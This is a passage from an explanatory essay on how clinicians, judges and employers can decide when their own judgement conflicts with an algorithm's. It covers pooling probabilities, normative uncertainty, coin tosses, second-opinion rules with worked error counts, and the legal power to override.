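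Parity can't arise in the scan case as described, because the payoffs of 4 and 6 already put benefit and harm on one scale. It could arise when someone sets those numbers, for example by asking how many extra months of life would make up for permanent hearing loss.

The small-improvement test doesn't separate parity from ignorance. A clinician who knows only that the probability is between 50% and 70% will also stay undecided when the side effects become slightly milder. She should ask whether she would still be torn if she knew all the facts. If she learned that the patient had the disease, she would treat him. But Herbert might learn exactly how long April and Ben would stay and how well each would work, and still not know whom to hire. Chang uses full information to distinguish the two cases in *How to Make Hard Choices*, because she holds that a hard choice can stay hard even when someone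 knows all the facts.

### When the probability is only a range

Suppose the base rate is 10% and the clinician has no idea how much her evidence overlaps with the system's. The pooled probability is 57% if the overlap is complete and 94% if there is none, so treating is worth between −0.3 and +3.4.

A cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value. That value is −0.3 for treating and zero for withholding, so on this rule she should withhold. But she would give up a possible 3.4 to avoid a possible loss of 0.3. Another rule is to choose the option that would lose her the least if it turned out to be wrong. She could lose 0.3 by treating and 3.4 by withholding, so on this rule she should treat. She should also treat if she uses the midpoint of the range, about 75%.

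Another problem with the cautious rule is that its answer depends on what counts as zero. Withholding came out as perfectly safe only because the calculation scored it as zero for every patient, including sick patients, who aren't safe untreated. Suppose we instead give zero to a healthy patient left untreated and to a sick patient who gets treated, −6 to a healthy patient who gets treated, and −4 to a sick patient left untreated. Treatment still makes the same difference to each patient, so the threshold is still 60%. But the worst expected value is now about −2.6 for treating and −3.8 for withholding, so the cautious rule now favours treatment.

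A range can therefore turn into a clash of methods, since she now has to choose between rules for handling it.

### What a clash of methods costs

With a base rate of 50%, the expected value of treating is −0.5 if she takes the plain average, 55%, and +0.3 if she multiplies the odds, which gives 63%. Using the wrong rule loses her at most 0.5 in expectation. That is small compared with the 4 or 6 at stake for the patient, so she has little reason to agonise over which rule to use.

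With a base rate of 10%, the product rises to 94%, so treating is worth +3.4. The choice of rule now matters, and one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other.

She might follow the rule she finds more plausible. Courtney Cox's *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) gives two reasons against doing this under *normative uncertainty*, which means being unsure what one ought to do. Cox is a law professor and her examples are about judges, but she counts doubts about how to weigh evidence as normative uncertainty too.

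In one of her examples, a judge is 51% confident in a legal theory on which she may rule for either side, and 49% confident in a theory on which ruling for the defendant is a mistake. If the judge considers only the theory she favours, she might rule for the defendant and needlessly take a 49% chance of making a mistake, since ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable on both theories. In another example, the judge is 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and 10% confident in one on which ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. If she follows the theory she favours, she takes a 10% chance of making a huge mistake in order to avoid a minor one.

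The clinician's problem is like the judge's second case. Suppose she is 80% confident in the plain average and 20% confident in the product of the odds. The expected value of treating is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 3.4, or about +0.3, so she should treat, even though following the method she trusts more would mean withholding treatment. To justify treatment, she needs about 13% confidence in the product if the base rate is 10%, and a little over 60% if it is 50%.

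### Comparing values across views

This calculation works because both pooling rules produce a probability, and the same payoffs apply to either one. Many normative disagreements have no such common scale. *What to do when you don't know what to do* (Sepielli, 2009) proposes multiplying an action's value on each view by one's confidence in that view, then adding the results. It is difficult, however, to compare the size of a value difference on one view with the size of a difference on another.

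Suppose the system recommends a treatment that the patient has said he doesn't want. On one view, only his health matters, and treating him is better by 2. On another, treating him against his wishes is a serious wrong. If the clinician is 60% confident in the view about health and counts the wrong as 1, treating is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or +0.8. If she counts the wrong as 10, it is worth −2.8. Neither view determines which number she should use. Cox notes that some views don't assign degrees of value, which makes the calculation impossible.

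### The regress of methods

Weighing the pooling rules by one's confidence in them is itself a method, and someone could doubt it. She might then weigh that method against its rivals, but she would need yet another method to do so. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns this worry into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An option is rationally permissible for someone only if a correct rule permits it and that rule applies to her, given her beliefs.
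2. If she gives some credence to a rival rule that forbids the option, the correct rule applies to her only if a higher-level rule takes account of her doubt and permits the option.
3. At every level, she ought to have at least a little doubt about which rule is correct.
4. So nothing is ever rationally permissible for her.

Since the conclusion is absurd, one of the first three steps must be false. Tarsney accepts the third, because questions about basic norms are hard and people have even less evidence to work with than physicists do. He rejects the second, which assumes that a rule binds only those who believe in it strongly enough.

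He considers two other solutions. Philip Trammell has shown that under certain conditions, the methods at higher and higher levels eventually agree. For example, the clinician could combine the figures of 55% and 94% with a plain average, which gives 74%, or with the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 81%. If she isn't sure which to use, she can combine 74% and 81% in the same two ways. Both results are about 78%. After that, it hardly matters which method she uses, and every answer from the second level onwards is above 60%.

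This works because each method gives a result strictly between the figures it combines. Following the rule you trust most, however, returns one of the original figures, and multiplying the odds can give a result above both. Tarsney therefore doubts that agreement at higher levels is a general solution. A clinician doesn't need one, because she only has to check whether the methods she takes seriously lead to different treatments.

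Andrew Sepielli offers the other way out. He distinguishes doubts that someone would admit to if asked from doubts that leave her feeling directionless. A guitarist can play a familiar chord even if he wouldn't bet his life on the names of the strings. Perhaps a clinician may similarly act on a method as long as she isn't consciously doubting it. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act, but not why they are justified in ignoring the risk of being wrong. Under this approach, the clinician would also benefit from not thinking about her methods.

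Tarsney's own answer is that at least one rule applies to everyone, including people who doubt it. He proposes the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. When they are unsure, he takes it to require choosing the option with the highest expected value across the views they find possible. The regress then stops at the second level.

Someone who rejects expected value will find this dogmatic, but any theory of choice has to apply to some people who reject it. Otherwise it would apply to nobody who had thought hard enough to have doubts. Stopping there also doesn't assume that either the clinician or the system is right, because the principle contains nothing about shadows or algorithms. Tarsney's argument concerns ideal reasoners, for whom thinking takes no time or effort. He allows that there may be other grounds for rejecting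 the second step when it does, and a clinician whose patient is getting worse has good reason to stop at whichever level she has reached.

### Gathering evidence and keeping options open

The scan case rules out further tests, but real hospitals often have them, and they are most useful when the options are tied. At a 60% chance that the patient is sick, treating and withholding are both worth zero. A perfect test would let the clinician treat only if the patient was sick, which is worth 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. The test is therefore worth doing if its combined burden in money, discomfort and delay is no more than 2.4 on the same scale.

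| Probability of disease | Value of the better option now | Added by a perfect test | Added by a 90% accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 (withhold) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0 (either) | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 63% | 0.3 (treat) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 94% | 3.4 (treat) | 0.4 | 0 |

The imperfect test in the last column gives the right answer for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. At a probability of 94% it adds nothing, because a negative result would lower the probability only to 63% and she would still treat. If she is undecided between 55% and 63%, the test is worth about 1.7 at either probability, so she can order it without choosing a pooling rule. If she is undecided between 55% and 94%, she can't tell from the table whether to order it. But if she is equally confident in the two rules, her own probability is about 74%, and the test adds roughly 1.1.

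Waiting for a result can also make treatment less effective. Suppose a week's delay reduces the benefit for a sick patient from 4 to 3. If the chance of disease is 60%, waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. The doctor could instead start treatment now and stop it if the result shows no disease. If a week of needless treatment does a harm of 1, this is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1, or 2.0.

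Starting now is better than waiting whenever the probability is above 50%. All the pooled figures are above that, so she can choose a reversible option without resolving the dispute between the rules. Treatment is the reversible option here. Waiting may not be, because the disease may become untreatable in the meantime, though people often assume that doing nothing keeps their options open. Reversibility has no such value if she won't learn anything later, since she would have no reason to change course.

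An option that is reversible for the decision-maker may not be reversible for others. Herbert could hire April for a trial period, but by the time he changed his mind, Ben might have taken a worse job. A judge can release a defendant but can't give back the days already spent in jail.

### Picking and tossing a coin

If the probability is exactly 60% and no test is available, more thought will not produce a reason to prefer treating. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish *choosing* from *picking* in a 1977 paper, which Sunstein credits in *Picking vs. Choosing* as a major influence on his work. We choose when we take an option because we prefer it, and pick when we are indifferent between the options. In one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans has a reason to take a can, but no reason to take one rather than the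 one beside it.

According to the sceptical argument at the start, any choice between the clinician's judgement and the system's would be arbitrary. In an exact tie, she does have to pick arbitrarily, but this isn't irrational, because no other way of deciding has a higher expected value. The patient may still come to great harm, but the clinician can't improve his prospects by thinking longer.

Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin. The first distinction matters here because a clinician who believes she is picking may be acting on a hunch in her own favour. Suppose she treats 100 conflicts over yes-or-no answers as ties and "picks" her own answer in 72 of them, as often as people kept theirs in the hotel review experiment. If they are ties, and each side is right in half of them, she loses nothing. But if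 the system is right in 60, and her picks are unrelated to which side is right, she will be right in only about 46. She would be right in about 50 if she tossed a coin, and in 60 if she followed the system.

People picking between their own answer and an algorithm's don't always favour their own. Albright's bail judges leaned towards the algorithm in borderline cases, perhaps because they could face worse consequences for a bad outcome if they had gone against it. A hospital that requires a written explanation for every override gives its clinicians a similar reason to pick the system's answer. A coin toss is a better way to break a tie because these incentives don't affect it.

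Tossing a coin is a poor way to settle a clash of methods. If a clinician is equally confident in the figures of 55% and 94%, treating is worth about 1.4, and tossing a coin gives up half of that on average. Treating is the better option even though she doesn't know which rule is correct.

It also matters who else uses the same system. If ten companies use one hiring system and all follow it in close cases, an applicant ranked just below the cutoff gets ten rejections. If each company tosses its own coin in those cases instead, she has about a 99.9% chance of at least one offer. If the close cases really are ties, the average quality of the people hired is the same either way.

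### Committing to one option

Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) argues that the options in hard choices are comparable but on a par, and that this leaves room for commitment. When someone's existing reasons are on a par, she can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Chang accepts coin tosses between equally good options but thinks they are the wrong response to parity. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* explains that someone who never commits drifts and leaves the world to decide for her.

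The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox, and Is Ethics a Waste of Time* (2018) applies the idea to medicine, where relieving suffering may conflict with preserving life or with parents' rights over their child's treatment. It recommends actively choosing and committing to care about some of these values more than others, rather than leaving the decision to chance. Fredkin's paradox is that people find a choice harder the more evenly matched the options are, even though it then matters less which they take. That is true of near-ties, but options on a par may differ enormously, so taking a long time over them needn't be a mistake.

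Commitment can't settle a dispute about facts. If the clinician stands behind her 30% estimate, that doesn't make the patient any less likely to have the disease. If she mistakes a factual dispute for a hard choice between values, the advice to commit will make her stubborn.

When values really are on a par, the person who makes the commitment must be entitled to make it. A patient can commit himself to a longer life or a more comfortable one because he is the one who has to live it. It is much less clear why a clinician's commitment should give him a reason to accept what she prefers. Herbert is in a better position than the clinician, at least if his company lets him decide what sort of staff it wants. He could commit to hiring the most talented applicants and accept that some will leave early. If he were serious, he would apply the same standard to the next brilliant applicant, whoever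 it was. Because a pick doesn't bind him in later cases like this, a commitment is easier to check for bias.

### What uncertain judges write

Cox thinks that judges who decide by coin toss, or by weighing theories they are unsure of, usually can't say so without defeating their own purpose.

In her example, Turner sees a driverless car heading for a broken-down van full of law students. She hacks into the car and turns it right, knowing it will hit a cyclist, Primo, who then sues her. Judge Hugh Mann is equally confident in two theories of how he should rule. On one, he should rule for Primo, because nobody may use a person's body as a mere means of saving others. On the other, he should rule for Turner, because public necessity is a complete defence. On both theories, the wrong ruling would be an obvious and equally serious mistake.

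The two rulings seem perfectly balanced to the judge, Cox, so he thinks he may rationally toss a coin. Suppose the coin favours Turner. Cox could write an opinion explaining that necessity is a complete defence, or he could add that the case was hard and he tossed a coin. But the opinion that mentions the coin is a different ruling, and it is obviously wrong on both theories, because the one thing they agree on is that this case isn't a toss-up. To have a chance of ruling as he ought to, Cox has to leave the coin out of his opinion.

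So his published reasons won't match the reasons he acted on, even though he is honest in his aims and rational throughout. Cox argues that the same happens when the odds are less even and when the judge uses more respectable methods, such as comparing expected values or asking which party could more easily bear the loss. She uses this against people who oppose automated judges because machines can't give the real reasons for their decisions. If conscientious human judges don't give their real reasons either, this objection gives us no reason to prefer them.

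Cox doesn't conclude that machines should therefore take over. Developers usually have to choose a machine's objective in advance, and when they are unsure what it should be, they often just pick one. The machine's decisions then don't reflect those doubts, which a judge could have considered in each case. She thinks the better question is how much to settle in advance, and admits she has no general method for answering it.

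Her argument about disclosure is valid for Judge Mann, but it depends on a peculiarity of his job. His opinion is part of his ruling and helps to shape the law, so admitting the coin toss changes what he has done. The admission would also contradict both of the theories he thinks might be correct. A clinician's explanation to a patient doesn't change the treatment, and no sensible view of medicine implies that every scan has an obvious reading. If the clinician says that the evidence was evenly balanced, she is reporting something true about the case.

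Babic and colleagues would also be less troubled by the mismatch, since they think a decision needs sound reasons more than an accurate account of its causes. But that view doesn't fully settle this case, because the judge's opinion might be perfectly sound, and an equally sound opinion for Primo was ready in case the coin had landed the other way.

### Justifying a pick to those affected

Before breaking a tie by chance, the clinician should ask the patient. If treating and withholding are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for avoiding the side effects is a reason to withhold, just as a small improvement in that option would be. Asking would settle many apparent ties in medicine. It doesn't help in hiring, where April and Ben both want the job, or in bail hearings, where the defendant's preference is obvious and can't decide the matter.

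When chance decides, a person can justify the procedure but not the choice of one option over the other. The clinician can explain that she estimated 30% and the system 80%, that the best combined figure was right at the threshold, and that no test could have given an answer in time. But she would have to invent a reason for treating this patient rather than withholding treatment. The patient can still object that she skipped a test or ignored a better record, so she has a reason to write down how she reached the tie before she breaks it.

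April has a stronger complaint if Herbert simply picks Ben than if he tosses a coin. He may sincerely believe that he had no reason to prefer Ben, but neither he nor April can rule out that her race influenced him. With a coin toss, she would at least know that she had the same chance as Ben, provided Herbert had judged them equal beforehand and would have accepted the result if she had won. Hospitals, courts and companies can fix such procedures in advance, so that nobody has to rely on the decision-maker's word.

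## Rules for deferring, overruling and asking for a second opinion

A coin toss agreed in advance settles only exact ties. An institution can also adopt a rule for ordinary conflicts that determines whether staff should follow the system, follow their own judgement or bring in someone else.

### Why fix a rule in advance

A rule adopted in advance can't depend on anyone's reading of the disputed scan. If a hospital decides in January what its clinicians should do when a program contradicts them, it has to rely on things like past results and costs, because the patient who arrives in March hasn't had his scan yet. The clinician can then follow the rule without assuming that either she or the program is right about the shadow. (The hospital can still beg the question on a larger scale, for instance if it tells clinicians to ignore the program because they feel sure that they read scans better.)

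A hospital has more evidence than a single clinician because it can combine the results of hundreds of conflicts, and it can do the calculations when no patient is waiting. Without a rule, two patients with the same scan and the same algorithm output may get different treatment because different people were on duty. Individual discretion has also worked poorly in some settings, such as the bail court where most judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule.

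Giving people no rule for when to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee them real discretion. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019. It sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Those offices ended up with something close to a rule of always deferring to the program, although nobody had compared that rule with the alternatives.

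### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a *rule of disagreement* for medical diagnosis. A physician makes a diagnosis, and an AI system then makes its own. If the two match, the physician may go ahead. If they conflict, she must ask another physician for a second opinion.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a colleague contradicts a physician's diagnosis, she has to justify her final decision. If the colleague agrees, she normally has no such burden.
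2. Two physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons, until one convinces the other or they realise that they need more evidence.
3. A physician can't exchange reasons with an AI system, because it doesn't give reasons of the right kind or respond to hers.
4. So a conflict with the system leaves her with a burden that she can't meet, unless another physician joins in.

Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation tools could fix the exchange between physician and system. They think tools like LIME only help a physician interpret an output, and that she brings her own assumptions to the interpretation. They also reject letting her adjust the system's settings, because she would keep adjusting them until the output looked sensible to her, and the system would no longer be a check on her diagnosis.

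Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague who disagrees with a physician's diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. They think the physician shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, even if the colleague had an excellent record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. In their view, adopting it would decide the disagreement in favour of one side without resolving it.

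The example is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the dead colleague's diagnosis is weaker evidence. His being unable to defend it doesn't make it any less likely to be correct, and the same is true of the figure left by the colleague who boarded a long flight. Kempt and Nagel accept that in places without doctors, the need for a diagnosis would outweigh worries about who is responsible for it. Their rule is for places with enough physicians to give a second opinion.

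A hospital that adopted the rule would have to decide what counts as a conflict. Two diagnoses can contradict each other, but it is less clear whether estimates of 30% and 80% do. The simplest solution is to call a colleague only when the two figures fall on opposite sides of the action threshold, since otherwise they lead to the same treatment.

The clinician also has to reach her diagnosis before she sees the system's. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel's short summary of the proposal, warns that physicians could look at the output first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. One of the paper's remedies is a program that only reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made.

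### The rules compared on 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinician and a system answer the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases. The clinician is wrong in 15% of them and the system in 10%, and their errors are independent. The final answers will include 150 errors if the clinician always overrides the system when they disagree, and 100 if she always defers to it.

The two conflict in 220 cases, and in another 15 they make the same error. Under the rule of disagreement, a colleague decides the 220 conflicts. If she also errs on 15% of cases, independently of the other two, she gets 33 of the conflicts wrong. Adding the 15 shared errors gives a total of 48 errors, less than half as many as always deferring would produce.

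A majority vote among the clinician, the colleague and the system on every case would also leave 48 errors, but the colleague would have to read all 1,000 scans. The rule saves her from reading the 780 scans on which the clinician and the system agree, because her vote couldn't change those results.

But physicians with similar training tend to find the same scans difficult. Suppose the colleague errs in 60% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong, while her overall error rate is still 15%. She makes 90 errors where the clinician is wrong and 60 where the clinician is right. She repeats the clinician's error in 81 of the 135 conflicts where the clinician is wrong, and errs in only 6 of the 85 where the system is wrong. Adding the 15 errors that the clinician and the system share gives 102, so the rule is now slightly worse than always deferring to the system.

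| Rule | Readings by a colleague | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Always override | 0 | 150 |
| Always defer | 0 | 100 |
| Colleague decides conflicts, independent errors | 220 | 48 |
| Colleague decides conflicts, errs in 50% of the cases the clinician gets wrong | 220 | 90 |
| Colleague decides conflicts, errs in 60% of the cases the clinician gets wrong | 220 | 102 |

The rule stops being better than deferring when this overlap reaches about 58%, but it creates a lot of work for the colleague well before then. With independent errors, she reads about four scans for each error that the rule avoids compared with deferring. At an overlap of 50%, she reads 22 for each one.

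A high overlap also makes the second opinion misleading, because a colleague's agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. At 60% overlap, the colleague sides with the clinician against the algorithm in 160 of the 220 conflicts, and both physicians are wrong in 81 of those, or about half.

The hospital has some control over the overlap. The EDPS describes two ways to organise a review by two people. In a sequential review, one person decides and the other then checks the decision. In a parallel review, both judge the case without knowing what the other thinks, so neither can influence the other. A colleague who reads a scan this way may still make the same mistake as the clinician because they had the same teachers.

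In these figures, the second opinion counts only as a vote. Kempt and Nagel want the two physicians to discuss the case. Discussion could produce better decisions than a vote if one physician has noticed something the other can check, but worse ones if the more confident physician talks the other out of a correct reading.

### When the clinician and the system agree

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) accept that a physician can't exchange reasons with an opaque system, but reject the claim that only disagreement needs justification. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has to explain why she was unsure, why she chose this colleague and what she learned from him. If he agrees with her, she still needs to know why, because he may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and they could both be wrong.

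Jongsma and Sand argue that the same is true of a system. Physicians who don't want their views naively confirmed must be able to say why they count the output as confirmation, and opacity makes this difficult. To be consistent, they would then need another physician's opinion whether they agreed with the system or not. Diagnosis would take longer than it did before the hospital had the system, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

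It isn't necessarily a problem if the algorithm reaches the clinician's conclusion by a different route, because agreement counts for more when the two use separate evidence. But Jongsma and Sand are right that the clinician often won't know whether they did.

A hospital with too few physicians has a good reason to reserve second opinions for cases where the clinician and the algorithm conflict. In the comparison with independent errors, the clinician is wrong in 61% of the conflicts but in only 2% of the agreements. Having a colleague read the agreements too wouldn't reduce errors if a majority decided, because the clinician and the algorithm already form one. If the colleague's opinion prevailed instead, it would correct about 13 errors and introduce about 115. The extra readings would help only if the colleague could explain her dissent well enough for the clinician to see when it was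 justified.

The objection is much stronger if the clinician and the system tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose their error rates are unchanged, but they are both wrong on 90 cases. They now agree on 930 cases and are wrong in almost 10% of those. The colleague sees only the 70 conflicts, so even if she never made a mistake, 90 errors would remain, nearly as many as if the clinician always deferred to the system.

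Rosenbacke and colleagues, whom Pozzi and colleagues cite, call such cases *false confirmation* and consider them especially dangerous in medicine because the agreement strengthens a physician's belief in a wrong decision and gives her less reason to question the output. The rule of disagreement misses these errors because it lets her proceed whenever the system agrees with her.

A hospital can estimate how often the clinician and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis by picking 100 agreements at random and establishing what was really wrong with each patient. It should expect about two errors if the clinician and the system err independently, and about ten if they share 90 errors per 1,000 cases. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds an error only after the decision has taken effect, and does nothing for people whose cases aren't in the sample. It therefore recommends checking more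 cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Consistent with this, Jongsma and Sand suggest that physicians learn to watch for declines in a system's accuracy and to check the quality of its input data. These duties apply whether or not the system agrees with the physician about a particular patient.

### The blood clot case

The comparison of 1,000 cases assumes that every question has a correct yes-or-no answer. Pozzi and colleagues designed the case of Dr Parker and PE-TER, the imaginary program that recommends treatments for blood clots in the lung, partly to show how much this assumption leaves out.

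The patient has sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain, a fast heartbeat and chronic kidney disease. Up to 30% of patients with an untreated acute clot in the lung die. But his clot is in a small artery, and some studies suggest that such clots don't always need treatment. Blood thinners can also cause serious bleeding, and he has bled from the gut before. Clinical guidelines don't settle whether he should get the full dose that PE-TER recommends or the monitoring without treatment that Dr Parker prefers.

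Pozzi and colleagues object to all three rules she might follow. If she always deferred, she might rely on the program too much, and she would struggle to explain her choice of treatment to the patient. She would also be acting on the program's performance alone, although the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable and on what the patient has told her.

A user who always overruled the program could never make better decisions because of it. Pozzi and colleagues add that overruling a safety system can cause harm. In 2015, five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, after someone overruled its computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no similar documented cases from medical AI, and that the guidelines they criticise don't require people to overrule a system in every conflict. Their more serious complaint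 is that phrases like "when necessary" leave users to work out when overruling is necessary.

Asking another physician takes time, and a clot in the lung needs prompt treatment. The colleague might also recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and Dr Parker would then have three conflicting recommendations. Even if she and the colleague came to agree, they would still disagree with the program.

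The objection about delay is weaker than it looks, since Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch. If PE-TER is right that the patient needs treatment, a short delay would matter, but letting her override the program immediately would leave him untreated for longer. A third recommendation can also help if the colleague knows a better treatment than either of the two under discussion.

### Evidence, weight and values

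Pozzi and colleagues think Dr Parker should first ask what the conflict is about. She and PE-TER may be using different *evidence*. The program may rely mainly on the scan, while she can see how the patient looks and how much he is suffering. They may be using the same evidence but giving it different *weight*, for example if both take the earlier bleeding into account but PE-TER gives it less weight. Or the conflict may be over *values*. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's avoids the risk of a dangerous clot, while Dr Parker's avoids the risk of a serious bleed.

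Each kind of conflict calls for a different response. If Dr Parker knows something that PE-TER wasn't given, she can ask whether it is strong enough to justify an override. If she and PE-TER weigh the earlier bleeding differently, she can look for figures on how often similar patients bleed on a full dose. The patient may have a view on whether a bleed is worse than a clot, which those figures can't settle.

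She may not be able to tell which kind of conflict she faces, though. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, the more types of evidence a program uses, the harder it is to see how much weight it gives each one. The developers could help by having PE-TER report separate probabilities for a dangerous clot and a serious bleed. If those matched her own, she would know the disagreement was about values.

Pozzi and colleagues see a short course of blood thinners as a way to take account of PE-TER's recommendation without fully following it. Such a compromise can be better or worse than both original proposals. Suppose that bleeding from a full dose has an expected harm of 4, and that leaving a dangerous clot untreated does a harm of 10. If there is a 40% chance that the clot is dangerous, a full dose and no treatment both have an expected harm of 4. Now suppose that a short course halves the expected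 harm from bleeding to 2 and reduces the harm from a dangerous clot to 3. Its expected harm is 2 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.2, so it is the best option. But if it only reduces the harm from a dangerous clot to 6, its expected harm is 4.4, which is worse than either original plan. Dr Parker therefore has to judge the short course on its merits, because a plan isn't better just for lying between two recommendations.

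### What guidance remains

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have one standard protocol for every kind of disagreement, because the sources vary too much and both sides may be wrong, or both right for different reasons. They think clinicians don't always need to resolve a disagreement, because it can reveal real uncertainty and make them more careful.

Someone still has to decide tonight whether the patient gets the drug. More care may lead Dr Parker to repeat a test or talk to the patient again, but after that, caution alone doesn't favour either treatment. Pozzi and colleagues say that she must take the output into account, depending on the context, the patient's condition and her own knowledge and confidence. This is true, but she can't work out from it how much the output should count.

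Their argument is against using one rule for every conflict, but it allows narrower rules. A hospital could adopt a rule for one program that answers one question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and leave decisions like Dr Parker's to discussion with the patient. Pozzi and colleagues mention an exception for programs that detect eye damage from diabetes, whose output can sometimes be enough on its own.

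A narrow rule might tell clinicians to follow the program unless they can name a relevant fact that it didn't receive, and to call a colleague if that fact is important but not decisive. The rule could also treat cases where only the program gives a warning differently from cases where only the clinician does, since the program may be much more reliable in one of these situations. The hospital would need records of past conflicts to choose well between such rules, and it should change the rule if the pattern in those records changes.

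### The power to override

Laws and professional guidelines mostly set out who may make the final decision. Once it applies, Article 14(4)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which Pozzi and colleagues quote, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The requirement holds only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have published similar recommendations for medicine.

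The legal power to override a system is valuable when something has plainly gone wrong, as with a scan from the wrong patient or a thousandfold overdose. But having it doesn't help a clinician decide what to do when she estimates 30% and the system estimates 80%. It allows her to override every output, none of them, or only those she has good reason to doubt.

Many people seem to think a physician's judgement should prevail over an algorithm's. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 844 new medical students in Munich. Of those who answered, 82.5% agreed that if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm differ about a treatment, the physician's judgement should be followed, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. Responding to a separate statement, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose.

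The survey took place in October 2019, in the students' first semester, and almost two thirds of them didn't feel well informed about AI in medicine, so it is weak evidence of what experienced doctors think now. The students also weren't told whether the algorithm was more accurate than the physician. In the comparison of 1,000 cases, where it was, always following the physician would lead to 50 more errors than always following the algorithm. A student could still have had good reasons for her answer, such as concern about who is responsible. Nearly all of the students wanted legal rules on liability for errors.

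People with the formal power to override an algorithm may also rarely use it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the program's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The rate alone doesn't show whether the officers agreed with the recommendations that often or had stopped judging for themselves.

We would learn more if the officers had written down their own judgements before seeing the program's. Suppose their judgements matched the program's in 78% of cases, as the clinician's do in the comparison. If they then followed the program in 95% of cases, they must have deferred to it in at least 17 of every 22 conflicts. Whether that was sensible would depend on whether the officers or the program was usually right, but their superiors would at least know how often the officers deferred.

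### The cost of going against a recommendation

One reason people defer to an algorithm is that they may be penalised for going against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a decision-maker who overrules an algorithm and turns out to be wrong suffers a personal penalty on top of the ordinary loss from the error. The penalty could be an audit, a malpractice suit or public criticism.

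This moves the clinician's action threshold. If the system recommends treatment, she will treat when the probability of disease is above H / (B + H + D). As before, B is the benefit of a needed treatment and H is the harm of a needless one. D is the extra harm to the clinician if she withholds treatment against the recommendation and the patient turns out to be sick.

With the riskier treatment, B is 4 and H is 6, so the threshold is 60% when D is 0 and 50% when D is 2. A clinician who averages 30% and 80% gets 55%. At that probability, the patient is better off without treatment, by 0.5 in expected value. But if D is 2, she treats him because withholding is too risky for her, even if her view of the scan hasn't changed.

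The extra penalty can also come from the clinician herself. People often feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and she may measure losses against the recommended action. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this has the same effect on her choices as a penalty from the institution. If she gives such losses one and a half times the weight of gains, she will behave as if D were 2 in this example.

People deciding whether to follow an algorithm are often under pressure to choose the more cautious option. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may end up in court, while one who orders an unnecessary test against a program's advice may annoy an insurer.

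McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a harsher penalty for deviating from recommendations never makes people follow them less often, and that a recommendation can do more harm than good. For example, a clinician might err on 15% of cases and a program on 20%. If she always follows the program because she is afraid of the consequences of deviating, she makes 50 more errors per 1,000 cases than she would without it, even though she might have learned something useful from its output.

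These results assume that the decision-maker makes perfect use of what she knows. The bail judges mostly didn't, and for people like them, making overrides slightly harder could help if it discouraged the weaker ones. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly say that it may improve decisions if the decision-maker weighs errors differently from the institution. A hospital that wants to make overrides easier should therefore first find out whether its clinicians' overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations.

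If they are, the hospital can reduce the pressure by having the algorithm sometimes withhold its recommendation, especially when its prediction is uncertain, so that the decision-maker has nothing to deviate from. McLaughlin and Spiess, who suggest this, prove that if she faces no penalty for deciding without a recommendation, some design of recommendations leads to decisions at least as good, on average, as those she or the algorithm would make alone. But withholding a probability also deprives her of information. A hospital could instead judge clinicians by their record over many overrides rather than by one bad outcome.

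The rule of disagreement may reduce the pressure too, because a clinician who overrides the system with a colleague's support doesn't have to take the blame alone. But the colleague may feel the same pressure if she knows which diagnosis came from the system, so it is better not to tell her.

The rule also means that every conflict causes a delay and a call to a busy colleague. The clinician can avoid both by changing her diagnosis to match the system's. Suppose she does this in half of the 220 conflicts, chosen without regard to who is right, and a colleague whose errors are independent of hers and the system's decides the rest. The number of errors rises from 48 to about 74. If the hospital records only her revised diagnoses, it will see half as many conflicts and may think that the clinician and the system are both getting better. The hospital can avoid this mistake by also recording the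 diagnosis she made before she saw the system's output.
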